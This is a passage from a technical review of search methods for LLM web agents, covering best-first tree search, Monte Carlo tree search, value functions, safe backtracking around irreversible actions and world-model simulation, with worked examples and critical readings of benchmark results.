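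Other systems have since adopted or extended the method. *WebOperator* (2025), a tree-search agent, uses a checklist-based reward model to rate candidate actions without executing them. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) also gives the reward model a prediction of the page each action would lead to. On WebPRMBench, another test with one preferred action and four rejected ones, this reward model scored higher than Web-Shepherd and the proprietary models. It was competitive with WebArbiter, which is trained to reason from explicit principles before choosing.

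As with the recorded steps that Fan and colleagues used, a higher score on either test doesn't guarantee more finished tasks.

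## Best-first tree search over browsing paths

If a verifier can score unfinished attempts, an agent that discovers it took the wrong route three pages ago can go back and try one it had passed over. Choosing among actions at a single step doesn't allow this. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh et al.) describes the first agent to raise success rates on realistic websites with tree search. The models it used are now old, but later search agents keep the same basic parts.

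### Five settings and a loop

A search agent keeps the alternatives that an ordinary agent discards when it picks one action at each step. It stores them in a tree, where each node is a browser state and each branch is an action, then explores the most promising unvisited node anywhere in the tree. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) writes this rule as s\* = arg max V(s), where V is the value function and s ranges over the unvisited nodes.

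Koh and colleagues' version has these parts:

- The **frontier** is the queue of pages waiting for a visit, with the highest-ranked page first.
- The **branching factor**, b, is the number of different actions the search tries from a page.
- The **depth**, d, is how many actions the search may go beyond the page where it began.
- The **budget**, c, is the number of pages that one search may score.
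- The **stopping threshold**, θ, is a score high enough to end the search at once.

The search repeats four steps:

1. Take the first page from the frontier and bring the browser to it.
2. Score the page with the value function, and remember it if it is the best so far.
3. If the score is at least θ, or the search has now scored c pages, stop and return to the best page.
4. Otherwise, unless the page is already at the maximum depth, propose b actions and add the pages they lead to to the frontier.

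When a search ends, the agent commits to the actions that lead to the best page. It then empties the frontier and starts a new search from that page. The budget therefore applies to each search, and a task may involve several searches.

In the main experiments, b and d were 5 and c was 20. The agent could commit to at most five actions per task, but that limit understates how much it interacted with the site, because the browser carried out many more actions during the searches.

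### Twenty proposals and twenty judgments

To find candidate actions, the search runs the model 20 times on the same prompt and keeps the five most common actions. Majority voting counts the answers in the same way but keeps only the most common one. An action that the model proposes one time in ten has an 88% chance of appearing among 20 samples (1 − 0.9²⁰). Majority voting would almost never choose that action, but the search will try it if it is among the top five.

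The value function is a prompt to a multimodal model, in most of the experiments GPT-4o. The model receives the instruction, up to d recent screenshots, the earlier actions, the current address and any reply the agent has given. It reasons and then judges whether the attempt has succeeded. If not, it also says whether the agent is on the right track. Success counts as 1, failure on the right track as 0.5, and any other failure or an unusable reply as 0. The model does this 20 times for each page, and the value is the average:

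v = (number of successes + 0.5 × number on the right track) / 20

The prompt has different rules for three kinds of task. If the user wants information, the attempt succeeds only when the agent has stopped and given the right answer, so a page that displays the answer should score no more than 0.5. If the user wants to reach a page, success depends on the final screenshot and address. If the user wants to change something, the agent must have submitted the change, so typing a review without posting it counts as a failure.

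An average value of 0.5 can mean that all 20 judgments were "on the right track", or that ten were "success" and ten were failures. In the second case the standard error is about 0.11, so another 20 judgments could easily average 0.4 or 0.6.

Fried's *Benchmarks and Tree Search for Multimodal LLM Web Agents* traces a real search in which small differences in score mattered. The agent had to add two cans of fruit from the same brand to a shop's comparison page. Without search, it added the first can, went back to the homepage and got lost. With search, the start page scored 0.5 and the pages after it scored between 0.2 and 0.68, several of them only 0.05 apart. The tenth action the search tried led to a page that scored 1.0. The order of exploration was probably partly due to chance, but the search still found the right path within its budget.

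### A worked example

Suppose the user wants the page for the cheapest red blanket, and the browser starts on the blanket category page. The search has two branches per page, a budget of 4 and a threshold of 0.9. From the start page, action A opens the first red blanket on the list, and action B sorts the list by price.

| Visit | Page | Rank while waiting | Own score | Best page so far | New pages in the frontier |
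|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | – | 0.40 | Start | A and B, both at 0.40 |
| 2 | A | 0.40 | 0.20 | Start | A1 and A2, both at 0.20 |
| 3 | B | 0.40 | 0.65 | B | B1 and B2, both at 0.65 |
| 4 | B1 | 0.65 | 0.95 | B1 | None |

The start page's 0.40 could come from 16 judgments of "on the right track" and four of failure. Its children, A and B, have no scores yet, so the search uses their parent's score for both. Suppose it breaks the tie by visiting A first.

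A scores only 0.20, since nothing suggests that this blanket is the cheapest. Its two children enter the frontier at 0.20, behind B at 0.40. The search therefore leaves A's branch and visits B, which scores 0.65. B's children go to the front of the queue. The first of them, B1, is the page of the cheapest red blanket, and it scores 0.95 from 18 judgments of success and two of "on the right track". The search ends because this score is above the threshold, though it has also just used up its budget.

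Reaching B1 from the start takes two actions, but the browser carried out four. Koh and colleagues store each waiting page as the list of actions that leads to it, and the browser visits a page by returning to the initial state and replaying that list. A and B took one action each, and B1 took two because the browser had to repeat the sort before opening the blanket's page. (Their pseudocode also executes every candidate action when its page joins the frontier, which would bring the total to 12, but that wouldn't fit their aim of avoiding extra trips back by delaying the scores.) Replaying takes time, and it can't undo an order that has been placed.

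Ranking unvisited children by their parent's score means the ranking is always one step out of date. With a larger budget, the search would have tried B2 next even if B1 had scored only 0.10, because B2 was queued at its parent's score of 0.65. Scoring every child immediately would fix this, but the browser would have to open each one and go back before the search could decide where to go next.

With a budget of 3, the search would have ended at B, with a best score of 0.65. The agent would then have committed to sorting by price and started a new search from the sorted list. A small budget can still lead to the right page, as long as each search ends on a better page than it started from. An agent that commits to a bad page has a harder time recovering, because the new search starts with an empty frontier.

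### What search added in 2024

Koh and colleagues tested the search on all 910 VisualWebArena tasks and all 812 WebArena tasks. Each agent, with or without search, could commit to at most five actions.

| Benchmark | Agent | Value function | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 18.9% | 26.4% |
| VisualWebArena | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini | 9.1% | 14.4% |
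| VisualWebArena | Llama-3-70B | GPT-4o | 7.6% | 16.7% |
| VisualWebArena | Llama-3-70B | LLaVA-1.6-34B | 7.6% | 13.5% |
| VisualWebArena | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o | 9.1% | 16.2% |
| WebArena | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 15.0% | 19.2% |
| WebArena | Llama-3-70B | GPT-4o | 7.6% | 10.1% |

GPT-4o's 7.5-point gain from search on VisualWebArena is almost four standard errors, even treating the two runs as independent samples. Its 4.2-point gain on WebArena is a little over two. The scores on both benchmarks are far below those of current agents, so they are useful mainly for comparing the same model with and without search.

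A longer step limit doesn't explain the gain. An earlier version of the GPT-4o agent reached 19.8% on VisualWebArena with up to 30 actions and no search. The extra steps could only extend the one path the agent had chosen.

Llama-3-70B more than doubled its success rate with search, partly because a stronger model scored its pages. The gain fell from 9.1 points to 5.9 when the open model LLaVA did the scoring. GPT-4o mini gained 5.3 points when it scored pages itself, so search doesn't need a judge that is stronger than the agent.

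The gains on WebArena may be smaller because the value function relies heavily on screenshots and doesn't receive the accessibility tree. Koh and colleagues suggest that this suits VisualWebArena, whose tasks depend on images, better than WebArena, where the relevant evidence is often text.

*ExACT* (2024), which proposes a different search method, reran this one as a baseline. Like the original experiment, it used GPT-4o and all of VisualWebArena, but its agent without search was stronger than the original's. Search raised success from 28.6% to 33.8% on the classified-ads site, from 13.8% to 21.9% on the forum and from 23.2% to 30.3% in the shop. The forum gained the most in this rerun but had gained the least in the original experiment, at 3.4 points. The overall benefit seems real, but the differences between sites probably aren't worth explaining.

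Both experiments also divided the tasks by the number of actions a person would need.

| Human actions needed | Koh, no search | Koh, search | ExACT, no search | ExACT, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 34.2% | 42.3% | 42.4% | 45.9% |
| 4 to 9 | 12.7% | 22.2% | 20.9% | 29.6% |
| 10 or more | 10.2% | 14.9% | 11.6% | 18.4% |

Medium tasks gained the most in both the original results and the rerun. Koh and colleagues emphasise the relative gains, which were 75% for medium tasks and 24% for easy ones. In percentage points, the gains were much closer, at 9.5 and 8.1. Search plausibly helps less on easy tasks because some need only one or two actions. The original results are weak evidence for this, but the rerun supports it better, with gains of 8.7 points on medium tasks and 3.5 on easy ones.

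An agent limited to five actions can complete some tasks labeled as taking a person ten, because the difficulty labels are rough estimates by the people who wrote the tasks and some tasks have shorter routes. Most hard tasks probably couldn't be completed within five actions, and Koh and colleagues expected deeper trees to help with them.

### Budget, depth and breadth

Koh and colleagues tested individual settings on 200 VisualWebArena tasks, half from the shop and a quarter from each of the other two sites. GPT-4o solved 24.5% of these tasks without search, 32.0% with a budget of 5 pages per search, and 37.0% with a budget of 20.

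More than half the gain came from the first five pages. The next 15 pages added 5 points, or ten tasks. That is about one and a half standard errors if the two runs gave different results on 40 tasks. So the evidence is strong that search helps, but weaker that a larger budget keeps helping.

The subset also overstates the benefit of search. With the same settings, search raised the score by 12.5 points to 37.0% on the subset, but by only 7.5 points to 26.4% on the full benchmark. The ablations are therefore better for comparing settings than for predicting how much an agent will gain from search.

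The next table covers different depths and breadths with the budget fixed at 20. The third column gives the most pages each search could score, which is the smaller of 20 and the size of the complete tree. This column isn't from the paper.

| Depth | Branches | Most pages per search | Success on 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 1 | – | 24.5% |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 26.0% |
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 32.0% |
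| 2 | 3 | 13 | 31.5% |
| 2 | 5 | 20 | 35.0% |
| 3 | 5 | 20 | 35.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 37.0% |

In a tree with depth 1 and five branches, the agent tries five actions from the start page, looks at the page each one produces, and commits to the best. This alone gave 7.5 of the 12.5 points. It matches the result for a deep tree with a budget of 5, which scores about the same number of pages.

Koh and colleagues conclude that good performance needs both depth and breadth. But the larger trees also used more compute, so the effect of shape is hard to separate from the effect of compute. The last three rows are the fairest comparison because all three searches can use the full budget. Going from depth 2 to depth 5 added 2 points, or four tasks. The experiment gives good reason to look one or two actions ahead, but very little to look five ahead.

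Results from *WebOperator*, a later best-first search, also suggest that gains don't always come from the tree itself. Its GPT-4o agent solved 54.8% of 155 WebArena tasks when it compared several candidate actions at each step but couldn't return to earlier pages. With a simple tree search added, it solved 51.6%, a drop of five tasks that could be chance. The rate rose to 58.7% only after the agent was given better rules for choosing which untried action to take next, and therefore when to return to an earlier page.

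*WebOperator*'s success on the full WebArena benchmark rose with its budget, from 24.4% with 5 steps to 42.7% with 10 and 54.6% with 20. However, this budget covers the whole task, so 5 steps may be too few to finish even by a perfect route. Part of the rise therefore comes from the longer step limit. Koh and colleagues' curve doesn't have this problem, because their budget resets with each search and the limit stays at five committed actions.

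### What a better value function would add

Koh and colleagues also changed how the search scores pages, again on the 200 tasks and with a budget of 20:

| Value function | Success |
|---|---|
| No search | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o, one judgment per page | 28.5% |
| GPT-4o, average of 20 judgments | 37.0% |
| The benchmark's oracle | 43.5% |

Averaging added 8.5 points without changing the model or the prompt. Andrade and colleagues found that a majority vote of eight judgments was hardly better than a single judgment at detecting failed attempts, but a search uses judgments to rank pages. A single judgment can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so many unfinished pages tie at 0.5 and the search cannot rank them. An average of 20 can separate a page that looks slightly promising from a very promising one, even if a majority vote would score them the same.

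Averaging also keeps a single mistaken "success" verdict from ending the search. Koh and colleagues' description of one search implies that it would have stopped early only at a value of 1.0, which requires every judgment to be "success". Suppose a wrong page has a 30% chance of that verdict each time. A search that uses one judgment would stop there 30% of the time, but 20 independent judgments would almost never all be "success". Averaging can't help if the model makes the same mistake in every judgment, as it often does with failed attempts that look plausible.

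A value function can be useful even when it doesn't identify success with confidence. In one WebArena task, the search used up its budget without finding a page that scored 1.0. The agent committed to the highest-scoring path, at 0.68, which was correct.

The search solved 87 of the 200 tasks with the oracle and 74 with GPT-4o's averaged judgments, so perfect recognition of success would have added only 13 tasks. On the 113 tasks it didn't solve even with the oracle, the search never reached a successful state that the oracle could recognise, so solving them would have required better candidate actions or more exploration. Fried likewise sees room for improvement in both the agent and the value function.

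A value function could beat the oracle's 43.5% with the same budget if it recognised success perfectly and also ranked unfinished pages well. The oracle gives 1 to a finished task and 0 to everything else, so a good first step, such as sorting by price, scores no higher than a bad one.

### Search against whole attempts

The same value function can choose among complete attempts. Koh and colleagues ran the plain agent three times on each of the 200 tasks and submitted the attempt with the highest score. This reranking solved 28.5% of the tasks, and its success rate levelled off near 30% with more attempts. Search solved 32.0% with a budget of 5 and 37.0% with a budget of 20.

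Search may do better than repeated whole attempts partly because it can keep the correct early steps. If a whole attempt fails because of a mistake at the fourth step, the next attempt has to get the first three right again. Search can return to the page just before the mistake and try a different action. In one classified-ads task, which asked for the post with a particular picture, the agent would have failed if it had taken the first action it sampled at each step. With search, it saw where those actions led, abandoned them and found the post.

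Search is also designed to try unlikely actions. Suppose a task depends on two decisions, and at each one the model samples the right action 20% of the time. A single attempt gets both right 4% of the time, and at least one of five attempts does so 18% of the time. If the right action is always among the top five candidates, a search with an accurate value function needs to score at most 11 pages: the start, its five children, and the five children of the right one. Fried similarly argues that because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with length, it helps to score pages along the way instead of waiting for complete attempts.

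That advantage depends on the value function being accurate for unfinished work. Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, tested this on database queries and school maths problems. They simulated judges of different accuracy by randomly inverting correct scores. Tree search did worse than reranking when the judge was at most 80% accurate, and did better only at about 90%. With real models as judges, tree search was 10 to 20 times slower than the simpler methods and hardly more accurate.

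GPT-4o was probably less than 90% accurate at judging web pages, yet search still beat reranking on web tasks. One likely reason is that a web page gives a judge more evidence than half a database query does. Chen and colleagues had the model complete each partial query before judging it, and these completions took most of the time. In the browser, every action produces a real page, which shows whether the list is now sorted by price. Chen and colleagues also found that feedback from running the programs made their judges more accurate. Their 90% threshold may therefore not apply to web agents, but their warning about weak judges probably does.

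### Was the compute comparable?

Koh and colleagues say that a search with a budget of 5 uses about as much compute as five whole attempts. Their own compute estimate makes it possible to check this. If scoring one page, with all 20 judgments, takes one unit of compute, then proposing actions from a page takes about two, because that prompt is longer.

A search that exhausts its budget scores c pages and proposes actions from at most c − 1 of them, since it stops after scoring the last page. It uses up to c + 2(c − 1) = 3c − 2 units. A task needs one search if the first one finds the goal, and about five if each search moves the agent forward by a single action. A whole attempt with five actions and one final score uses up to 11 units.

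| Method | Units, one full search | Units, five full searches | Units, whole attempts | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 attempts, reranked | – | – | 33 | 28.5% |
| 5 attempts, reranked | – | – | 55 | About 30% |
| Search, budget 5 | 13 | 65 | – | 32.0% |
| Search, budget 20 | 58 | 290 | – | 37.0% |

On these figures, the claim about a budget of 5 is reasonable. The search uses anywhere from a quarter as much compute as five whole attempts to slightly more than they use. The calculation may overestimate the compute for whole attempts, though, because it assumes 20 samples for every action, and a plain agent needs only one.

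But at that budget, search beats reranking by only about 2 points, or four tasks out of 200, which is too small a lead to show that search makes better use of the same compute.

The lead of about 7 points at a budget of 20 is more convincing, at roughly two standard errors if the methods gave different results on 40 tasks. But a search at that budget could use as little compute as 5 attempts or as much as 26. If reranking had levelled off, 26 attempts wouldn't have caught up, and search would be the better use of a large budget. If reranking was still improving slowly, the comparison would overstate search's advantage.

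Judging by measured token counts, the search probably used an amount of compute near the low end of the range. *ExACT* reran the method and found that search used 4.2 to 5.4 times as many tokens as one plain attempt on the three VisualWebArena sites, so five whole attempts would be a fair comparison even for a fairly large search. However, the rerun limited each search to five minutes, which may have cut some searches short and made token use look lower than it was in the original experiment.

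Token counts also exclude the time the browser spends resetting and replaying actions. A search has to wait for one page's score before choosing the next page to visit, whereas whole attempts can run in parallel.

Later comparisons have had the same difficulty. *Agent Alpha* (2026) reports a success rate of 64.3% for tree search on computer-use tasks and 54.3% for the best of three attempts, both with GPT-5 mini. But its successful runs took about 3.6 times as long with search, averaging 1,117 seconds compared with 313. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) found that predicting the results of actions instead of carrying them out was competitive with tree search on VisualWebArena and four to five times more efficient.

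## Monte Carlo tree search, simulated search and the problem of undoing actions

Best-first search ranks each waiting page by a single score, so one overrated page can use up much of the budget. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) instead keeps a running average score for each action and uses some of its visits on actions it has tried less often. It is best known from programs that play board games such as chess. These programs can easily undo a simulated move, but a web agent often can't undo a click, and much of the work on search for web agents addresses this problem.

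### Four stages and a formula

For every action a on every page s in its tree, MCTS stores three numbers. Q(s, a) is the average score of the pages the search has reached through that action, N(s, a) is how often it has gone that way, and P(a|s) is the probability that the model gives the action when it proposes candidates. In the version that *ExACT* uses, each round has four stages:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the agent's current page, the search follows the action with the highest Q + U, page after page, until it reaches one it hasn't expanded.
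2. **Expansion.** The model proposes candidate actions for that page.
3. **Evaluation.** The value function scores the page. (Classic MCTS plays on at random at this stage, but random clicking rarely completes a web task.)
4. **Backpropagation.** The search adds the score to the average of every action along the path and raises their visit counts by one.

When the budget runs out, the agent executes the most-visited action and starts a new tree from the resulting page. The term U is a bonus for actions with few visits:

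U(s, a) = c · P(a|s) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)),

where the sum runs over all the actions on the page and c, which is 1 in *ExACT*, sets the strength of the bonus.

Suppose the browser is on the blanket category page, and the search has made eight visits from there.

| Action | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the first red blanket | 0.6 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| Sort by price | 0.4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.88 |

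The search sorts by price even though opening the first red blanket has the better average, because two visits are too few to rule out sorting. If the resulting page scores 0.2, the average for sorting falls to 0.40 and its total to 0.70, so the search returns to the first blanket on the next visit. If the page scores 0.9, the total rises to 0.93 and the search continues down the sorted list.

Game programs can run thousands of these rounds, but a web agent typically runs only ten or twenty, which means many of its averages are based on one or two scores.

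### Lessons from earlier tasks and a debate about each page

*ExACT* adds two things to this search and calls the result reflective MCTS. The first is a memory of lessons. After each task, the system looks for the actions whose outcome most surprised the value function, which it measures as

error(aₜ) = |V(oₜ₊₁) − Q(oₜ, aₜ)|,

the gap between the score of the page right after the action and the average that the search found further along. For the three worst actions, the model describes the page it would have expected, compares that with the real page, and writes a short note on what to do differently. In one task, the agent typed "red Toyota" into the search box of a classifieds site, and the results weren't the listings it had expected.

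The system stores each note with an embedding of the task and page. In later tasks, it retrieves the two most similar notes, if they are similar enough, and adds them to the prompt. It also keeps notes about badly scored pages for the value function. None of this needs the oracle, because both V and Q come from the model.

The second addition replaces the average of 20 separate judgments with a debate. One model call generates an argument that the agent is on the right track, another generates an argument that it isn't, and a third uses both to pick one of several status labels, which the system converts to a score.

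The table gives the results on all 910 VisualWebArena tasks, with GPT-4o as the model throughout.

| Method | Classifieds | Forum | Shop | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 28.6% | 13.8% | 23.2% | 21.9% |
| Best-first search | 33.8% | 21.9% | 30.3% | About 29.2% |
| MCTS | 37.6% | 23.8% | 29.4% | 30.2% |
| MCTS with lessons | 40.2% | 25.2% | 31.9% | 32.5% |
| MCTS with lessons and debate | 41.0% | 28.7% | 32.3% | 33.7% |

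(The overall figure for best-first search is a weighted average of the three sites.)

Plain MCTS beat best-first search by only about 1 point, or nine tasks, and did slightly worse on shopping tasks. *ExACT* credits the gain to the way MCTS balances promising and untried actions, but the gap could be chance. The full method beat best-first search by 4.5 points, about two standard errors if the runs are independent, and most of that lead comes from what it adds to plain MCTS. Without the lessons about choosing actions, success fell to 30.2%, the same as plain MCTS. The researchers read 80 attempts and found ten tasks where the full method did better than best-first search, attributing six to the lessons and three to the selection formula.

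The lessons complicate the comparison, however, because the reflective agent carries them from one task to the next, whereas the other methods start each task afresh. Many VisualWebArena tasks share a template, so a lesson from one may help with a later task that is nearly identical. Users who often send an agent to the same shop would also benefit, but not those with a single task on a new site.

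The 33.7% is also not comparable with the 26.4% from the original best-first experiment, because *ExACT* reworded 127 tasks so that the instruction asked for the page's address, which the grader checks. On a sample of 75 classifieds tasks, this rewording alone raised the plain GPT-4o agent's score from about 15% to 27%.

The debate seemed to help most on hard tasks, where success rose from 19.9% to 23.6%, but success on easy tasks fell from 50.7% to 49.3%. The researchers think that on easy tasks the debate raises problems that don't exist. Most of the remaining errors were failures to understand the page. For example, the model mistook the cheapest item on the current page for the cheapest on the whole site. In a search, a value function that makes this mistake will give the wrong item a high score.

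### Training a model on search traces

Reflective MCTS used seven to ten times as many tokens as the plain agent, so *ExACT* tested whether GPT-4o could learn from the searches and then work without them. It ran the search on the 234 classifieds tasks, picked 65 attempts that the value function rated highly, and used them to fine-tune the model in two ways.

Imitation learning used only the actions the agent finally executed. Exploratory learning used the whole search, laid out as one attempt, including the wrong turns, the page scores and the steps back. The researchers dropped attempts with more than 20 actions, which left 35. All the agents in this experiment worked from text because OpenAI's fine-tuning service didn't yet accept images.

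| Agent | Success on 234 tasks | Tasks in its training set | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no training | 22.2% | – | – |
| GPT-4o with reflective MCTS | 32.1% | – | – |
| Imitation learning, no search | 31.2% | 80.0% | 12.4% |
| Exploratory learning, no search | 27.8% | 80.0% | 18.6% |

*ExACT* reports that exploratory learning keeps 87% of the search agent's performance (27.8% versus 32.1%), but the untrained model already scored 22.2% without search. Search added 9.9 points, of which exploratory learning kept 5.6 (57%) and imitation learning kept 9.0 (91%).

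Even those shares are too high, because the 234 tasks include the ones the models trained on. Imitation learning solved 73 tasks, 52 of them from its own training set. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement carries over to new tasks. The success rates on tasks outside the training sets, 12.4% and 18.6%, are both below the untrained model's 22.2%, but these tasks are probably harder than average because the training sets contained tasks on which the search had done well.

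The percentages also imply that there were 169 "other tasks" for imitation learning but 199 for exploratory learning, which had a smaller training set. The search had apparently done well on the 30 extra tasks. If the exploratory model solved 16 of those 30, it did no better than imitation on the remaining 169. *ExACT* does report that, on a set of 169 unseen tasks, both trained models improved on the untrained one when they could take more steps, and that exploratory learning gained more from the extra steps.

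The exploratory model learned to backtrack and try another route within a single attempt, without an external search program. In one example, it searched the classifieds site for a coffee maker with a touch screen, and the top result was a sofa. It concluded that the search function was unreliable, went back, and found the item through the category filter.

### Changing what the search explores

Since plain MCTS adds so little over simpler search, later methods have changed what a branch represents or how the search treats failure.

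*PLAN-MCTS* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches over short plans, such as "filter results by price", instead of single actions. A separate part of the agent works out the clicks and typing. The search estimates, from 0 to 1, how close the whole task is to completion, and multiplies that estimate by 1 if the agent carried out the plan or by 0 if it didn't. If the agent can't carry out a plan, another model call rewrites it before the search gives up on that branch. The model's history lists completed plans but not individual clicks.

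Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *WebUncertainty*, change what happens after a low score. The model gives each of its K candidate actions a confidence between 0 and 1. If E is the average confidence and H is the entropy of the confidences, scaled to run from 0 to 1, the method computes

EU = 1 − E and AU = H · E.

Epistemic uncertainty (EU) is high when the model has little confidence in any action, and aleatoric uncertainty (AU) is high when it has confidence in several. Three candidate actions with confidence 0.8 each give EU = 0.2 and AU = 0.8, while three with confidence 0.2 each give EU = 0.8 and AU = 0.2. A vote count would not distinguish these cases, because the candidates are tied in both.

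After a failure on a page with several good options (high aleatoric uncertainty, or AU), the search keeps the page's score and tries another option from there. If the model seemed unfamiliar with the site (high epistemic uncertainty, or EU), the search applies a penalty and backs up further. If the model was confident in one action and wrong, it proposes new actions. The penalty is much larger when both AU and EU are high, but this should be rare because their sum cannot exceed 1.

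*WebOperator* keeps best-first search but chooses what to try next based partly on whether an action can be undone. Branch-and-Browse, a 2025 system, splits the task into subtasks and keeps a memory of past actions and the pages they led to.

The table compares each full method with a simpler search on the same model. Models, tasks and agent programs differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

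| Method | Base model | Tasks | Simpler search | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLAN-MCTS | GPT-5 mini | 812 WebArena | 45.8% (MCTS over actions) | 55.3% |
| PLAN-MCTS | Qwen3-VL-32B | 812 WebArena | 29.3% (MCTS over actions) | 38.8% |
| WebUncertainty | Qwen-Max | 812 WebArena | 36.7% (standard MCTS) | 40.1% |
| WebOperator | GPT-4o | 155 WebArena-Lite | 51.6% (basic tree search) | 60.0% |
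| Branch-and-Browse | GPT-4o | 812 WebArena | – | 35.8% |

PLAN-MCTS has the clearest gain. With GPT-5 mini, it leads by 9.5 points, almost four standard errors. The 29.3% in the Qwen3-VL row looks like a misprint, because the scores for the individual sites average about 31%, but the lead would still be large with the corrected figure.

The same experiment supports the earlier finding about plain MCTS. With GPT-5 mini searching over single actions, MCTS scored 45.8% and a simpler search scored 45.5%. When the search was over plans, MCTS scored 55.3% and the simpler search 50.0%. Each plan covers several clicks, so ten rounds of search go further, which may be why the selection formula starts to matter. On the two sites where the researchers varied the search budget, PLAN-MCTS kept succeeding more often as the budget grew, while a search over actions used more tokens and hardly improved.

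WebUncertainty's 3.4-point gain on WebArena is about 1.4 standard errors. On 129 live-site tasks from WebVoyager, its uncertainty rules raised success from 54.3% to 63.6%, a gain of 12 tasks. With standard MCTS, the agent scored below AgentOccam, which simplifies the model's input instead of searching and scored 58.9% on WebVoyager and 38.4% on WebArena. So search can do worse than simplifying the input. With GPT-4 Turbo, WebUncertainty reached 46.9% on WebArena and AgentOccam reached 43.1%.

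### Why a browser is hard to rewind

Each round of MCTS starts again from the agent's current page and moves down the tree. In a browser, this requires restoring an earlier state, and a web page has several layers of state that behave differently.

*WebOperator* uses the term "temporary state" for typed text, scroll position, open menus and ticked boxes, which exist only in the open page. Going back or loading the page's address again brings up the right page but can lose this state, so an agent that returns to a half-written review may find an empty form. Cookies and the browser's local storage survive a page load, as does everything on the server, including baskets, orders and messages. The back button doesn't reverse changes on the server, so an order still stands after the agent leaves the confirmation page.

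On a self-hosted benchmark, a search agent can reset the site and replay its actions, as in best-first search, but this is slow. *ExACT* reports that the original best-first agent took 33 minutes per task on 20 classifieds tasks. Processing parts of each page in parallel and storing the processed versions of already visited pages cut this to about 10 minutes.

Replay can also go wrong without an error message. The classifieds site stores the user's search history, so a page may contain different elements on a second visit. The numbers beside the elements then shift, and "click [15]" clicks a different element. This affected 40% of the 20 tasks. Matching elements by their text instead of their number cut that to 10%. The success rate stayed between 35% and 45% throughout, but 20 tasks are too few to show whether the change affected it.

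Faster resets help too. VisualTreeSearch, another search agent, cut reset time from 50 seconds to 2. But only a site's owner can reset it, so *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* had to leave tree search out of its comparison of methods on live websites.

### Rewinding only what is safe

*WebOperator* tries to make backtracking work without a reset. It marks a page as a checkpoint if the page has its own address and looks the same after a refresh. To return to an earlier state, the agent loads the nearest checkpoint and repeats only the actions after it. For example, if the sorted list of blankets has its own address, the agent can load it directly and then repeat any scrolling it had done there.

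The agent repeats its earlier actions in a second browser tab. Before each one, it compares the page with the copy it saved on its first visit. If they differ, it closes the tab and stays on the page in the original tab. On sites that change constantly, the comparison may always fail, in which case the agent cannot backtrack. The second tab also doesn't isolate purchases, because both tabs normally use the same account and an order placed in either one applies to that account.

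The method therefore also needs to know which actions change something on the server, and it checks twice:

- **Before the action**, it treats button clicks and the Enter key as possibly destructive, unless the button has a harmless label such as "search" or "back". It treats links and scrolling as safe.
- **After the action**, it looks at what the browser sent. A GET request usually only fetches data, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests usually change it.

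The search explores safer actions before possibly destructive ones. If the second check confirms a change, the search discards every earlier page and makes the current page the root of a new tree, because the old pages may no longer match the site.

Only about 37% of the actions that the first check flagged turned out to be destructive. A false alarm does little harm because the agent tries the action later. Missing a destructive action is worse because, if a link cancels a subscription, the first check lets it through and the second detects the cancellation only after it has happened.

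*WebOperator* backtracked at least once in about 40% of the tasks it completed, and five or more times in fewer than 3%. Its safety measures changed success rates little. Adding the destructive-action rules and checkpoints to a basic tree search left success at 51.6%, and adding the second tab raised it from 58.7% to 60.0%, a gain of two tasks. But success rates may be the wrong measure of these safeguards, because a benchmark resets its shop afterwards, and if its grader checks only the latest order, an agent that also placed an unwanted order earlier can still pass.

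### Predicting pages instead of visiting them

Another remedy is to search without touching the site. A world model, in this context, is a model that predicts what an action will do to a page. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* uses one in a system called WebDreamer, which chooses each action as follows:

1. The model proposes several actions and removes the irrelevant ones.
2. For each remaining action, the world model describes in a sentence or two how the page would change.
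3. A value function scores each predicted result, much as in best-first search.
4. The browser executes the best action, and the agent repeats the process from the real page.

The last step limits the damage from bad predictions, because each decision starts from what actually happened. The table gives the results with GPT-4o as the agent. Dreamer-7B is a small world model trained on 3.1 million examples of web pages before and after an action.

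| Method | VisualWebArena, 233 tasks | Seconds per task | Online-Mind2Web, 100 tasks | Mind2Web-Live, 104 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 17.6% | 68–88 | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| Tree search in the browser | 26.2% | 749–972 | – | – |
| Predictions by GPT-4o | 23.6% | 179–234 | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| Predictions by Dreamer-7B | 21.9% | – | 35.0% | 24.0% |

On VisualWebArena, search using GPT-4o's predictions scored within 2.6 points of real search, a gap of six tasks. No single gain from these predictions reaches two standard errors, but scores rose on all three benchmarks, two of which use live websites.

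Having the value function rate the actions directly, without predicted pages, gave only a small improvement in the online shop. The predicted page descriptions therefore seem to add something beyond a second rating of the candidate actions.

### How prediction errors limit the search

WebDreamer still beat the agent without search on Online-Mind2Web when it predicted two or three steps ahead, but by less than when it predicted one. The researchers found that the model invented convenient next actions that the predicted page didn't offer, so every path looked fairly good and the scores no longer separated them. Errors also add up over successive predictions, so a deep tree of predicted pages would mostly contain pages that don't exist. If each prediction is independently right 80% of the time, three in a row are all right only 51% of the time.

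In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested how well models predict the result of a single action. They gave four leading models of the time a page and an action from WebArena, then asked which of two pages came next. The wrong option was a similar page from the same attempt. The models averaged 54.75% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

They also measured how much perfect predictions would help. Given only the current page, GPT-4o picked the right action from ten options 53% of the time. Given the true result of every action, it picked the right one 73% of the time. Better predictions could therefore help a lot, but the model still chose wrongly about a quarter of the time with perfect ones.

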